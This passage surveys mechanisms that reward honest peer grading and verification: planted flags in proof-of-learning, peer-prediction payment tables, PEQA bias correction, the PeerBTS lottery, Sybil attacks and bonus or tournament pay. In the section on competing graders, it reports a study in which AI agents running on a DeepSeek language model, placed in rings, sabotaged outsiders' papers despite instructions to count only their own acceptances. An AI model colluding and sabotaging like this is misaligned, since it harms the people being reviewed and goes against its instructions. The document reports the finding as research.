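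Zhao and colleagues calculated how a self-interested grader would behave without planted errors, if four other graders were honest and pay averaged twice the cost of checking. When every worker was honest, the grader did best by checking nothing. When a substantial share of workers faked a tenth of their stages, it was enough to check 20 to 30 of the 50 stages. Checking 20 stages reveals such a cheat 88% of the time, checking 30 reveals it 96% and checking all 50 reveals it 99.5%, so the last 20 stages add very little to the grader's chance of a reward but cost as much to check as the first 20.

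Planting fake training runs wouldn't prevent this partial laziness. A grader will probably discover a mostly fake run at the first stage and can stop there, while a mostly genuine one costs nearly as much to produce as a real run.

The paper's solution is to plant flags inside honest runs. The worker secretly chooses some stages, 20% in the experiments, and trains them with one of two alternative sets of random numbers. These stages are still valid training, so the flags do no harm. But a grader who repeats a flagged stage with the usual numbers gets a different result, and has to try one of the alternatives to identify the flag. With only one kind of flag, graders could report "flag" after any mismatch without looking further.

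Five graders check the same stages. If at least three agree on a stage, graders in the majority earn a reward for reporting a flag and nothing for reporting "normal", while anyone who disagreed with them pays a fine of twice the reward. If repeating a stage costs $2 and 20% of stages have flags, the paper's minimum reward is $22. A careful grader then earns an average of $4.40 per stage in rewards and spends $2.40 on an average of 1.2 attempts, for a net gain of $2. When the others are careful, a grader who always reports "normal" without checking loses an average of $8.80 per stage.

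In tests with small image-recognition models, checking 50 of 1,000 stages took each grader 6.1% of the time needed for training, so the flags added little computing time. The tests measured computing time and the detection of fake training, but not whether real graders respond to the payments.

### Capture-the-flag peer prediction

The majority vote in that scheme is a simple form of peer prediction. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao and colleagues replace it with a table of payments calculated to reward checking. Each grader's payment depends on their own report and another grader's. If there are more than two graders, each is paid the average of the payments they would get when paired with each of the others.

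In the paper's example, a quarter of stages have flag 1 and a quarter have flag 2. Each grader repeats a random half of the stages and reports the others as normal, so they find each flag half the time. A grader who finds flag 1 expects a careful colleague to report flag 1 with 50% probability and "normal" with 50%. One who finds nothing expects "normal" with 83% probability and each flag with 8%. Because these expectations differ, payments can be set so that reporting each finding honestly is most profitable.

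A linear program, a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, sets the payments. For every possible finding *x* and a safety margin *δ*, it requires that:

- *average pay for reporting x after finding x ≥ cost of finding x + δ*
- *average pay for any other report after finding x ≤ cost of finding x − δ*
- *average pay for any report made without checking ≤ −δ*

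The conditions guarantee that honest work covers its cost, that a grader who has checked does best by reporting honestly, and that a grader who reports without checking loses money on average. Among the tables that satisfy these conditions, the program picks the one whose largest payment or fine is smallest. Zhao and colleagues prove that a suitable table exists if honest work never looks dishonest and the forecasts that follow from different findings are distinct enough to form an invertible matrix.

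With a margin of 0.2, the payments are as follows, in multiples of the cost of repeating one stage:

| Grader's report | Other reports "normal" | Other reports flag 1 | Other reports flag 2 | Other reports "dishonest" | Average without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | 2.10 | −7.16 | −7.16 | −1.08 | −0.22 |
| Flag 1 | −1.54 | 6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 | −0.90 |
| Flag 2 | −1.54 | −4.46 | 6.47 | −1.24 | −0.90 |
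| "Dishonest" | −2.20 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 7.40 | −0.20 |

For example, a grader who always reports "normal" gains 2.10 on three-quarters of stages and loses 7.16 on the rest. A careful grader nets about 0.28 per stage after costs. If repeating a stage costs $2, the careful grader nets about $0.56 per stage, and no payment or fine exceeds $14.80.

All three guarantees assume that the other graders are honest. If everyone reports "normal" without checking, each grader earns 2.10 per stage, over seven times what careful graders keep. If everyone reports "dishonest", each earns 7.40. Both are equilibria, so planting flags doesn't remove the basic weakness of peer prediction. A buyer who knows that half the stages have flags would notice such uniform reports, but graders could still coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to check and gives a more plausible mixture of reports.

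The table's guarantee is proven only when malicious graders make up at most *δ* ÷ 2*N* of a grader's colleagues, where *N* is the largest payment. Here that limit is 0.2 ÷ 14.8, or about 1.35%, so a grader needs at least 74 colleagues before the guarantee allows for one who is malicious. Larger payments relative to the cost of checking can raise the limit, but only up to a point.

The payments don't deter graders from colluding by having one do the checking while the others copy the report. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the practical harm may be small because somebody has still done the work, although the buyer then pays several graders for one check.

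The program also calculates the payments assuming that no worker cheats. In the example, the guarantees hold as long as fewer than 4.5% of the proofs that graders check are dishonest. The paper's general theorem proves a much lower tolerance, under 0.1% with these numbers, so a buyer with different flags or costs would have to recalculate the 4.5% figure.

### When planted errors differ from real ones

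Truebit's graders see only a hash of each answer, so a forced error looks no different from a correct answer until they do the computation. Graders can see the whole of an essay or a piece of code, so they may spot a planted error by skimming. Suppose a grader can skim a submission for $0.50 and catch 90% of the planted errors. With errors in 5% of submissions and a $40 reward, skimming nets an average of $1.30 per submission and careful reading nets nothing. The reward has to rise to $300 before careful reading pays as well as skimming. If the planted errors are subtle enough that skimming catches only half, $60 is enough. If skimming catches them all, it pays better than careful reading whatever the reward.

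Somebody also has to know where the planted errors are. A company can keep its own list secret if it doesn't reuse the planted items too often. On a network without a trusted buyer, the worker may have the list. In the training example, if the worker leaked the list of flags, a grader could earn $4.40 per stage without repeating any stage.

Even graders who find every planted error may miss the real ones, as can happen with the flags in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. A grader whose first attempt doesn't match tries one of the two flags. If that doesn't match either, the grader reports the other flag without testing it, because flags are common and cheating is rare. A worker who fakes a stage can therefore claim that it has flag 1. Each grader then reports flag 1 or flag 2 at random, and the majority contradicts the worker only half the time.

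As a result, a worker who fakes a tenth of the stages has about an 8% chance of passing a 50-stage check, compared with 0.5% if graders recognised every fake stage they repeated. A grader who tried both alternatives and found that neither matched would have proof of cheating, but would be fined $44 for reporting it unless at least two other graders had done the same extra work.

If a buyer plants only factual errors in essays, graders have a reason to check facts but not to look for weak arguments. A grader who catches 90% of the planted errors probably catches 90% of the natural ones only if both kinds are equally hard to find.

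## Graders who compete with the people they grade

In most of the schemes so far, graders had no stake in what grade a submission received. That changes when they submit work of their own and compete for a prize. Suppose ten people share $1,000 in proportion to their scores, and every submission deserves 8 out of 10. Each should receive $100. If one of them is a rival's only grader and gives that rival 4, the total falls from 80 to 76 and the grader's own share rises to $105.26. Marking the rival down without reading the submission also saves the $2 cost of grading carefully. The buyer now has to make honest grading worth at least $7.26 more than sabotage, up from $2 when graders weren't competing.

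*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) reviews evidence that people mark down those they compete with. Employees gave coworkers lower marks when they were competing for promotion, and participants in laboratory contests sabotaged their peers to improve their own chances. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates conferences whose authors review each other's papers. Self-interested reviewers sabotaged rivals 10% of the time when everyone could submit the same number of papers, and 61% of the time when authors with higher past scores could submit more.

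### Removing the temptation

A peer selection rule is strategyproof, or impartial, if nobody can improve their chance of winning by misreporting their opinion of others. One such rule splits the participants into two groups and lets each group choose a fixed number of winners from the other. Marking someone down then helps only the other people in that person's group. But if each group gets two places and the best four people are all in one group, two of them lose out. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) proposes a more flexible version. According to *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (2025), Alon and colleagues showed that no strategyproof rule can always choose the best candidates without using chance.

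These rules also assume that participants care only about winning themselves. Olckers and Walsh cite entrepreneurs who favoured friends and family when competing for loans. AI agents also took sides in one of Li and colleagues' tests, in which agents running on a DeepSeek language model belonged to rings that boosted each other's papers. They were instructed to count only their own acceptances, but they sabotaged outsiders 39% of the time, compared with 12% for agents outside the rings.

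A strategyproof rule also can't reward effort if it treats everyone alike and participants report only their evaluations of each other, as *PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) proves. Suppose one report gave a participant a better chance of winning than another. Someone whose honest report was the second would gain by submitting the first, so the rule wouldn't be strategyproof. Every report must therefore give its author the same chance of winning, including one made up without reading anything.

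Lyon and colleagues extend this result to rules under which honesty is only an equilibrium. That extension is too broad, because their proof assumes that each reviewer's opinion is unrelated to everyone else's. Peer prediction relies on opinions being related, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's peer-prediction rule rewards effort using only grades.

### How PEQA works

PEQA, short for Peer Evaluation with Quality Assurance, lets graders influence their rivals' scores but cancels out any steady harshness. Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2024), in *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading*, designed it for courses in which a student's mark combines their own work with a score for grading:

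1. The instructor grades a few submissions, called probes. Each student grades *K* submissions, half of them probes, without knowing which are which.
2. A student's bias is the average difference between their grades and the instructor's on the probes. Their reliability is 1 divided by the variance of the errors that remain after subtracting the bias.
3. Each other submission gets a weighted average of its bias-corrected grades and the usual class average. A grader's weight is the square root of their reliability.
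4. Students see their scores and can appeal, in which case the instructor regrades the work.
5. For each non-probe submission, the grader earns *α × (squared error without this grader − squared error with this grader)*, where *α* is a scale that the instructor chooses.

Suppose Ann's grades on two probes are 2.5 and 1.5 points too low. Her bias is −2, and her remaining errors are half a point each way. Bob's grades are 3 points too high and 1 point too low, so his bias is +1 and his remaining errors are 2 points each way. Ann gets four times Bob's weight because her remaining errors are a quarter the size of his. Both then grade a submission that deserves 7. Ann gives it 5, which is corrected to 7, and Bob gives it 6, which is corrected to 5. Leaving out the class average, the score is (4 × 7 + 5) ÷ 5 = 6.6, while a plain average of their uncorrected grades would be 5.5.

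The author appeals and the instructor awards 7. The squared error was 0.16, and without Ann it would have been 4, so she earns 3.84*α*. Without Bob it would have been zero, so he loses 0.16*α*. (If a student makes the same error on both probes, the formula gives infinite reliability, so a working system needs a cap.)

If nobody appeals, the instructor never learns the right grade. TRUPEQA, the first version of the rule, counts the grader's contribution as zero in that case (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018, *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading*). This is safer than the algorithm printed in 2024, which treats the assigned score as correct and so would reward graders for pulling the score away from their colleagues' grades even when the colleagues were right.

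### What the PEQA theorems cover

The first theorem is that a more reliable grader has a higher expected payoff, whatever the other graders do, and that a grader's bias doesn't affect their expected payoff, because the correction removes the bias on average.

Competitiveness helps with the second part. If a careless grader is equally likely to push a score of 7 up to 8 or down to 6, the student keeps the 8 but appeals the 6 and gets the 7 back, for an average of 7.5. Careless grading therefore helps rivals, so a competitive grader wants to avoid it.

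The theorem requires that students care at least as much about their own mark as about everyone else's combined. They also have to know what their own work deserves and grade probes in the same way as other submissions. A student who marks down only strong work can defeat the correction. If they take 3 points off strong submissions and none off weak ones, and grade one probe of each kind, their estimated bias is −1.5. Strong submissions then still lose 1.5 points after the correction. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest estimating separate biases for strong and weak work, but haven't tested this.

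The theorem also assumes that careful grading costs nothing. It shows that reliability raises a grader's payoff, but not that the increase covers $2 of work, so the instructor may have to raise *α*.

A uniqueness theorem explains the square root. Among rules that take a weighted average of the usual class average and the bias-corrected grades, only those with weights proportional to the square root of reliability make reliable grading benefit the grader under every possible performance score, however small. Weighting by reliability itself would minimise the squared error if errors followed a bell curve. The square root gives a stronger incentive, but it made the squared error roughly 25% larger in a simulation. The theorem doesn't cover medians or other kinds of rule, so rules other than PEQA could also work.

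Another theorem shows that when effort is costly, the most efficient levels of effort are an equilibrium if the instructor adds a payment that compensates students for their rivals' success. The 2018 version had this result only for students who didn't compete. The 2024 version extends it to students who do, but requires everyone to have the same cost of effort and the same degree of competitiveness, which the instructor has to know. The theorem doesn't rule out other, less efficient equilibria.

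The printed proof also sets *α* too low. It divides the value of accuracy by *K*, so graders with four submissions each would receive a quarter of the value they add, but the argument holds only if they receive all of it.

### PEQA in the classroom

Chakraborty and colleagues surveyed 549 students at an Indian technical institute, and 49% expected classmates to grade aggressively to lower other people's scores. The survey asked about classmates because students might not admit to doing this themselves, so it doesn't show how many students actually grade this way.

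They then ran two sessions with students from a computing course. One used PEQA and the other gave each answer the median of its grades, as large online courses often do, with no reward for grading. Students graded five classmates' answers in each of three rounds. Their final rank determined their pay, from 50 rupees for the bottom quarter to 650 for the top quarter, plus 50 for attending. The table covers questions that students could appeal:

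| | Median | PEQA |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 27 | 42 |
| Average marking down, round 1 | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| Average marking down, round 2 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Average marking down, round 3 | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Wrong final scores, round 3 | 4 of 27 | 1 of 42 |

Students graded fairly until the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible, and then marked each other down about equally under both rules. PEQA didn't discourage this sabotage, but it prevented most of the damage to scores. The difference in wrong scores had a one-sided *p*-value of 0.03, which is modest evidence from one session under each rule.

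When Chakraborty and colleagues applied only the bias correction to the grades from the median session, the average error fell to zero. The correction therefore accounts for the whole improvement, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the performance score increases effort. There is a small hint that it might, because the figures in the 2018 paper show that in every PEQA round, grades varied less on questions that counted towards the performance score than on those that didn't. But the students worked under supervision in a computer lab, so they had little opportunity to be lazy.

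### The PeerBTS lottery

PeerBTS needs no trusted grades. A strategyproof rule fills *k* − *d* of the *k* available places, and a lottery that rewards good reviewing fills the other *d*. The lottery uses the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a relative of Prelec's method that works with as few as three people. Each reviewer says whether they approve of a submission and predicts what share of its reviewers will approve.

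To score a reviewer, the rule picks two colleagues who reviewed the same submission. It takes the first colleague's prediction, *y*, and raises it if the reviewer approves and lowers it if not, by the smaller of *y* and 1 − *y*. It then scores this adjusted prediction and the reviewer's own prediction against the second colleague's vote, giving up to one point for each.

Suppose the first colleague predicts a 40% chance of approval. The adjusted prediction is 80% if the reviewer approves and 0% if not. Approving pays more on average if the second colleague has more than a 40% chance of approving. A reviewer who likes the submission has one more piece of favourable evidence than the first colleague had, so they should put that chance above 40%.

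For each submission, the buyer holds a draw in which each of its *m* reviewers wins with probability *score ÷ 2m*, and with the remaining probability nobody wins. The buyer then picks *d* of these draws at random, and their winners get places. Reviewers can't gain by lowering colleagues' scores, because any probability a colleague loses goes to nobody. If someone wins a place under both rules, one place stays empty. If it passed to a runner-up instead, participants could vote a rival into the first list to remove them from the lottery.

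Lyon and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if each submission has at least three reviewers and all reviewers start with the same beliefs about how opinions form. Their model leaves out the effort of reviewing. Suppose half of all submissions deserve approval and reviewers who read are right 80% of the time. If everyone else is honest, reading earns an average of 1.54 points out of 2 and guessing earns 1.43. With 120 participants who review three submissions each, and ten lottery places, reading raises a participant's chance of a lottery place by only 0.44 percentage points. A place would have to be worth about $1,360 to make up for $6 worth of reading effort. With two lottery places, it would have to be worth about $6,800. People who are sure to win on merit gain nothing from reading, however much a lottery place is worth.

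In the paper's scheme, the buyer can raise scores to a power before the draw to give higher scores a larger advantage. The equilibrium proof then no longer holds, because a report that maximises the average score may not maximise the average of the score raised to that power. In the example, a reviewer who approves should predict 68% approval, but with an exponent of 8, predicting 100% increases their expected share of the draw by about half.

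Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Lyon and colleagues accept that the rule rewards reviewers for matching the others, however the others are grading, but argue that matching them still takes some effort. However, reviewers who all ranked submissions by length would disagree with each other less than honest reviewers would, and would probably score higher.

### Accuracy given up for the lottery

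In simulations with 120 participants and 20 places, Lyon and colleagues set the number of lottery places at two, five or ten. Fewer of the 20 best participants won as the lottery filled more places, even though the simulation assumed that better participants were also better at predicting votes. The combined rule held up better than the merit rule as opinions became noisier, but Lyon and colleagues still recommend reserving only a few places for the lottery.

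Even with the exponent at 8, they considered the rewards for good prediction small. The simulated reviewers didn't choose how much effort to make, so the results measure how much the lottery reduces accuracy but not how much extra effort might improve it.

A pilot at a workshop with 53 submissions and 60 reviewers tested whether reviewers can predict a paper's average final score. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.69 points on a five-point scale. Lyon and colleagues see this as encouraging, but the reviewers made their predictions during bidding, when they had written only brief first assessments. If a quick look is enough to predict the scores, a reward for accurate predictions may go to reviewers who only skim.

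### Peer grading at Berkeley

*No More Grading* (Ligon, 2026) describes a project course at the University of California, Berkeley, that uses neither probes nor a lottery. Each term, 45 to 60 students complete four projects in changing teams. They grade the other teams' work and their own teammates, and predict the grades they will receive.

The system corrects for harshness by subtracting each student's average on each question. Singular value decomposition then finds the combination of questions that captures most of the remaining variation. Each team's score is the median across graders. The team's work and the student's contribution to it each count for 45% of the project grade. How sharply a student distinguishes between teams counts for 5%, and the accuracy of their two predictions counts for another 5%.

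Like PEQA, this scheme makes uniform harshness pointless and needs no instructor grades. But it doesn't measure whether a student's ratings are accurate. The 5% for distinguishing between teams depends only on how widely a student's scores vary, so a student who gives extreme scores at random does very well. The prediction reward is meant to discourage students from inflating their self-ratings, but those ratings don't count towards the grade in any other way.

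Ligon proves no theorem about incentives. He argues informally that students can't gain much by manipulating the system, because a median changes little unless most graders collude. He reports that in practice the questions tend to get roughly equal weight, which is consistent with their all measuring quality, and that the expected grade distribution resembles that of other Berkeley economics courses. He developed the system over eight years, and earlier versions used simpler methods. He doesn't compare its grades with an instructor's or measure how often students try to cheat, so its long use shows that a course can run this way, but not that the grades are accurate or that the incentives work.

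### When one person holds several accounts

On an anonymous token network, one person can compete under several names (a Sybil attack). Strategyproof selection then loses its guarantee, because someone with an account in each of the two groups can use one to mark down the other's rivals. Li and colleagues prove that if members of a ring of *k* reviewers care about the ring's total success, each act of sabotage is worth *k* times as much to them. One person with *k* accounts is in the same position.

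Random assignment limits how often the accounts can help each other. If a submission has *R* graders and its author controls *m* of the *A* − 1 other accounts, the chance that at least one grader is the author's is at most

*R × m ÷ (A − 1)*

If a group holds 20 of 10,000 accounts, the chance that at least one of four graders comes from the group is about 0.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that growth protects a conference, but this holds only if the group stays the same size. A person who can open accounts freely could hold 200, which raises the chance to about 8%. Choosing graders in proportion to stake avoids this, because splitting a stake across more accounts doesn't increase the total. If graders can choose their work, growth no longer protects the network. When one in ten of the accounts' requests to grade each other is granted, the chance for 20 accounts is 87%, however large the network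 is.

PEQA's bias correction can work for each account separately, but it needs a trusted grader and secret probes. In a class of 1,000 people who grade four submissions each, the rule allows as few as three probes. About 667 people would then grade each probe, while other submissions would have about two graders each. Someone with ten accounts would see the same few submissions repeatedly, and could grade those fairly and mark down the rest. Giving every submission the same number of graders would hide the probes, but half of all submissions would then have to be probes.

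The performance score is also open to manipulation, because it pays graders for their marginal contribution. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) notes that bidders can manipulate the best-known auction rule of this kind, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, by using false names. Suppose one person controls both graders of a submission that deserves 7, and reports 4 from one account and 9 from the other. With equal weights and no adjustment for the class average, the score is 6.5 and the author appeals. The score would have been 9 without the first report and 4 without the second. The accounts therefore earn 3.75*α* and 8.75*α* for correcting each other's errors. They would have earned nothing if both had reported 7.

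PeerBTS gives every account its own chances in the lottery, and an account that guesses still scores well over half the maximum. If the same person also controls the account of the second colleague in the scoring rule, they can predict that colleague's vote perfectly without reading anything. The equilibrium proof doesn't cover this case because it treats the reviewers as separate people.

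## Turning scores into payments

The rules so far give careful graders higher average scores, but the buyer still has to convert those scores into money. Paying a fixed rate per point can cost the buyer many times what the effort costs the grader. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) gives an example in which the lowest possible score is zero, full effort costs a grader $10 and earns an average of 10 points, and 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. Going from 90% to full effort costs the grader $1 and adds only 0.1 points, so the buyer has to pay $10 per point to make it worthwhile. That comes to an average of $100 for work that costs the grader $10.

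If the buyer could subtract 9 points from every score first, the average payment would fall to $10, but an unlucky grader could owe up to $90, which limited liability rules out. (The paper subtracts 9.9 points, which would reduce the average payment to $1.)

### The budget for a given level of effort

Paying a fixed sum per point is called linear pay. The main alternatives are a threshold bonus, which pays one sum to anyone whose score reaches a set level, and a tournament, which pays according to rank. To compare them, Zhang and Schoenebeck look for the smallest average total payment that meets three conditions:

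- No payment is below zero.
- Each grader's average pay covers the cost of their effort.
- When everyone works at the target level, no grader gains by working more or less.

The second condition means the budget must be at least the total cost of the effort. For a grader who reads 100 submissions at a cost of $2 each, the minimum is $200.

### One bonus for many submissions

Suppose the buyer checks 100 of a grader's submissions. As before, careful graders match the trusted grade 80% of the time and guessers 50%. Linear pay has to be $6.67 per match, so a careful grader earns an average of $533 for $200 worth of work.

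The buyer could instead pay a single bonus of $200 for at least 65 matches. A careful grader is almost certain to get it and a guesser has a 0.2% chance, so effort costs the buyer only about $2 per submission, with no fines or deposits. (To make careful work strictly better than guessing, the bonus has to be about 40 cents higher.)

The flaw is that graders profit most by reading only about 70 of the 100 submissions. Someone who reads 70 and guesses the other 30 saves $60 and still has a 93% chance of the bonus, so they lose only about $13 of expected pay.

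Reading one more submission affects the bonus only if the grader would otherwise fall exactly one match short:

*value of reading one more submission = bonus × 0.3 × chance that the other 99 produce exactly one match fewer than the threshold*

The 0.3 is the difference between the two match rates. With a threshold of 65, reading the hundredth submission is worth less than one cent to a grader who has read the other 99. The value is highest when the threshold is around 80, the most likely result of careful work. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, prove a related result: in contests where winners must also meet a minimum standard, the best standard is always at a mode, or peak, of the distribution of performance.

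However, a careful grader reaches 80 matches only 56% of the time, so the bonus would have to be $357 to cover the cost of the work on average. A lower threshold makes pay more predictable. If the bonus just covers that cost, 75 is the lowest threshold that still makes it worthwhile to read everything. The bonus is then about $220, and a careful grader gets it 91% of the time.

Skimming requires a further adjustment. If a grader can skim for $0.50 per submission and match 70% of the time, linear pay has to rise to $15 per match, or $1,200 on average for a careful grader. A threshold of 75 makes skimming everything unprofitable, but skimming about a fifth of the submissions still gains a few dollars. A $250 bonus for 77 matches removes that gain too. The table shows what a grader keeps on average after the cost of effort:

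| Payment for 100 checked submissions | Reads all | Reads 70, guesses 30 | Skims all | Guesses all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.67 per match | $333 | $333 | $417 | $333 |
| $200 for at least 65 matches | $0 | $47 | $127 | $0 |
| $220 for at least 75 matches | $1 | −$94 | −$14 | $0 |
| $250 for at least 77 matches | $3 | −$115 | −$31 | $0 |
| $20 for each match beyond 70 | $0 | −$95 | −$13 | $0 |

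The last rule is linear pay with a high starting point. It deters skimming as effectively as the $250 bonus and also costs about $200 on average. But a careful grader goes unpaid only 1% of the time, compared with 19% under the bonus, so most people would prefer it.

### What volume buys

With more checks, the role of luck shrinks. If graders can only read or guess, the following bonuses make reading everything worthwhile:

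| Checked submissions | Matches needed | Bonus | Chance that a careful grader gets it | Average pay per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $6.67 | 80% | $5.33 |
| 10 | 8 | $32.10 | 68% | $2.18 |
| 100 | 75 | $220 | 91% | $2.01 |
| 1,000 | 775 | $2,050 | 98% | $2.00 |

The buyer doesn't have to check everything a grader does. If someone grades 1,000 submissions and the buyer secretly checks a random 100, the threshold of 75 still works with a bonus of $2,200. Ten such graders could grade 10,000 submissions, which would take 1,000 trusted grades and about $20,000. The $50 prize for each checked match, described earlier, needed about 1,330 trusted grades and $53,000.

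Pooling also makes the chance-corrected rule affordable. When 95% of submissions are good, adding a point to every score to avoid negative payments costs about $60 per submission. The buyer could instead pay a bonus of about $4,500 to anyone who scores at least 34 points over 1,000 submissions. Careful graders would earn the bonus about half the time and graders who toss a coin about 7% of the time, for an average cost of $2.30 per submission. But about half of the careful graders would do $2,000 worth of work for nothing, so a real scheme would need many more submissions per grader or a guaranteed minimum payment.

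A large bonus also gives the buyer a reason to hide evidence that a grader has earned it. *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2016) studies a firm that monitors workers by comparing their answers. If the firm can commit to revealing the other workers' answers truthfully, its best policy is to monitor with an arbitrarily small probability. If it can hide them, the probability of monitoring has to stay above some positive minimum.

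### When the largest payment is fixed

A course mark can't exceed 100%, so an instructor can't keep raising the bonus until students make an effort. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) look for the rule that most strongly rewards students for reading the work they grade when every score must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. They took up the question because standard scoring rules had failed to motivate effort in peer grading.

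In their model, a grader forecasts a submission's true mark, and the instructor later reveals it. A grader who hasn't read the submission can only forecast the class average, *μ*. One who has read it forecasts *r*, which may be higher or lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible reward for reading, as a share of the maximum payment, is

*average of max(r − μ, 0) ÷ the larger of μ and 1 − μ*

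The rule that achieves this depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the average. If 70% of submissions are good, the rule pays the full amount for correctly identifying a bad submission, three-sevenths of that for correctly identifying a good one, and nothing for a mistake. Always reporting "good" then pays the same on average as always reporting "bad", so graders who guess gain nothing by favouring either answer.

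The table gives the maximum payment needed to cover a $2 reading cost if graders are right 80% of the time and the trusted grade is perfect. The quadratic rule, a standard scoring rule, deducts the squared error of the forecast.

| Rule | 70% of submissions are good | 95% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay for every correct grade | $20 | No amount is enough |
| Quadratic rule | $30 | $436 |
| Optimal rule | $11 | $67 |

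The instructor needs to know only the class average to use the optimal rule, and can estimate it from past grades with little loss.

Marking schemes often have several criteria, such as whether a proof has a base case and whether its argument is clear. The usual approach is to score each criterion separately and add up the results. Li and colleagues propose scoring only the criterion on which the grader's own forecasts imply the highest expected score. This is usually the most surprising one, such as a rare mistake that the grader is confident about.

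Suppose there are ten criteria, each met by half of all submissions, and reading a submission has a 10% chance of settling each one. If the grader's payment adds up separate scores for each criterion, reading earns the grader only an extra 5% of the maximum payment. Scoring only the grader's best criterion raises this to 33%, because a reader has a 65% chance of settling at least one. Li and colleagues prove that the best rule of this kind always provides at least an eighth of the largest possible incentive, while separate scoring can fall short by a factor as large as the number of criteria.

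The proof assumes that a grader either reads the whole submission or doesn't read it at all. A real grader could find one obvious mistake, report it confidently and stop, and this rule would give them little reason to keep reading.

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) models graders who choose which of many tasks to work on. Each task has a yes-or-no answer, and both answers are equally likely. Working on a task costs *c* and reveals the answer with probability *p*. Otherwise the grader learns nothing. For a single task, the smallest maximum payment that makes the work worthwhile is 2*c* ÷ *p*. A correct answer earns that amount, "don't know" earns half, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If *c* is $2 and *p* is 60%, a correct answer pays $6.67 and "don't know" pays $3.33.

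When there are many tasks, Hartline and colleagues use two kinds of rule. A truncated rule adds up the task scores, subtracts a constant, and limits the result to between zero and the maximum payment. The payment of $20 for each match beyond 70 has the same basic form. A truncated rule works when the total score is predictable. If graders rarely learn the answer to any given task, a threshold rule can work better. It pays the maximum to a grader who gets a set number of answers right and none wrong, and graders who fall short of that number can guess the remaining answers.

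The better of the two rules achieves at least 1/1,091 of the value of the best possible rule. This guarantee is very weak, but it holds for every combination of costs and probabilities in the model, and finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general. A second result allows a larger maximum payment. If a buyer who could see effort would need to pay $200, a buyer who can't see it can get work worth at least as much by using a truncated rule with a maximum payment of $2,200.

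Both papers limit the largest payment but not the average payment, which works better for marks than for money. Under the $2,200 rule, even someone who did nothing would receive about $1,100.

### Tournaments

To set a fixed threshold, the buyer must know how well careful graders will do. If a batch is unusually hard and careful graders match only 75% of the time, they will reach 77 matches in only about 37% of cases, so they will earn an average of $93 from the $250 bonus for $200 worth of work. *Sequential Peer Prediction* addresses a related problem, in which the buyer doesn't know what effort costs graders, by adjusting the reward over several rounds as answers come in.

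In a large group, a tournament that pays $250 to each of the top 80% of graders has roughly the same effect as a threshold of 77 in a normal batch, and the threshold falls automatically if everyone finds the work harder. The total bill is also fixed in advance. But the bill stays the same if everyone's grading gets worse, so a group of graders can gain by agreeing to slow down together.

Zhang and Schoenebeck work out the best prizes for graders with equal ability, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If scores are noisy, the effort condition is harder to meet than the requirement to cover costs. A single prize for the top grader is then cheapest, because extra effort raises the chance of coming first more than the chance of any other rank. *Optimal Tournaments* reaches a similar conclusion for a fixed budget and a broader class of noise.

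When scores are more accurate, a single prize can be large enough to motivate graders but too small to cover the cost of their effort. In one of Zhang and Schoenebeck's examples, an $80 prize leads ten graders to each put in effort that costs them $10, so they lose $2 each on average. Raising the prize would change how hard they work, so the buyer can instead spread the money over more graders, for example by giving equal prizes to everyone above a certain rank. If graders especially dislike being paid less than their effort costs them, the best scheme pays nothing to the lowest-ranked graders, exactly the cost of effort to those in the middle, and a larger bonus to the winner.

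The budget also depends on the quality of the scores, which Zhang and Schoenebeck summarise as

*sensitivity = rise in average score per unit of effort ÷ standard deviation of the score*

Graders who read instead of guessing get an average of 30 more matches in 100 checks. A careful grader's result has a standard deviation of 4, so the sensitivity, which is the gain divided by the standard deviation, is 7.5. With 25 checks, it is 3.75. Higher sensitivity lowers the budget only until the budget equals the cost of effort.

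### Why bonuses can reward lying

Most proofs about peer prediction concern average scores. With linear pay, the report with the highest average score also earns the most money on average. But if only the top score wins a prize, a grader may prefer a report that lowers the average and makes extreme results more likely. Zhang and Schoenebeck show that a score with enough spread comes first almost half the time, however many rivals there are, while an honest grader in a group of ten has only a 10% chance of coming first.

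*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* shows how this affects a version of the Peer Truth Serum in which a match scores 1 divided by the known frequency of the answer. Suppose 70% of submissions are good and graders are 80% accurate, so 38% of honest reports are "bad". A match on "bad" scores 2.63, the maximum. An honest grader averages 1.32 points per submission, and a grader who always reports "bad" averages 1. But the honest grader gets the maximum on only 22% of submissions, while the grader who always reports "bad" gets it on 38%, so a bonus for top scores on single submissions would favour lying.

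A minimum standard can cause the opposite problem. Suppose two graders share two submissions, and the buyer uses each submission once to measure agreement and once to estimate chance agreement. An honest grader then gets the lowest possible chance-corrected score about 5% of the time. A grader who always reports "good" never gets that score, so a rule that punished only the lowest score would encourage that strategy.

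To keep graders honest, Zhang and Schoenebeck suggest adding random noise to every score before ranking. The noise masks differences in the spread of scores but doesn't change how much lying lowers a grader's average score. They prove that enough noise works in a winner-take-all tournament, provided every lie lowers the average score. In many of their simulations, noise with five times the standard deviation of the original score was enough. That much noise cuts sensitivity to about a fifth, which can greatly increase the budget, though they call it reasonably small. They still found tournaments with this noise much more cost-effective than linear pay.

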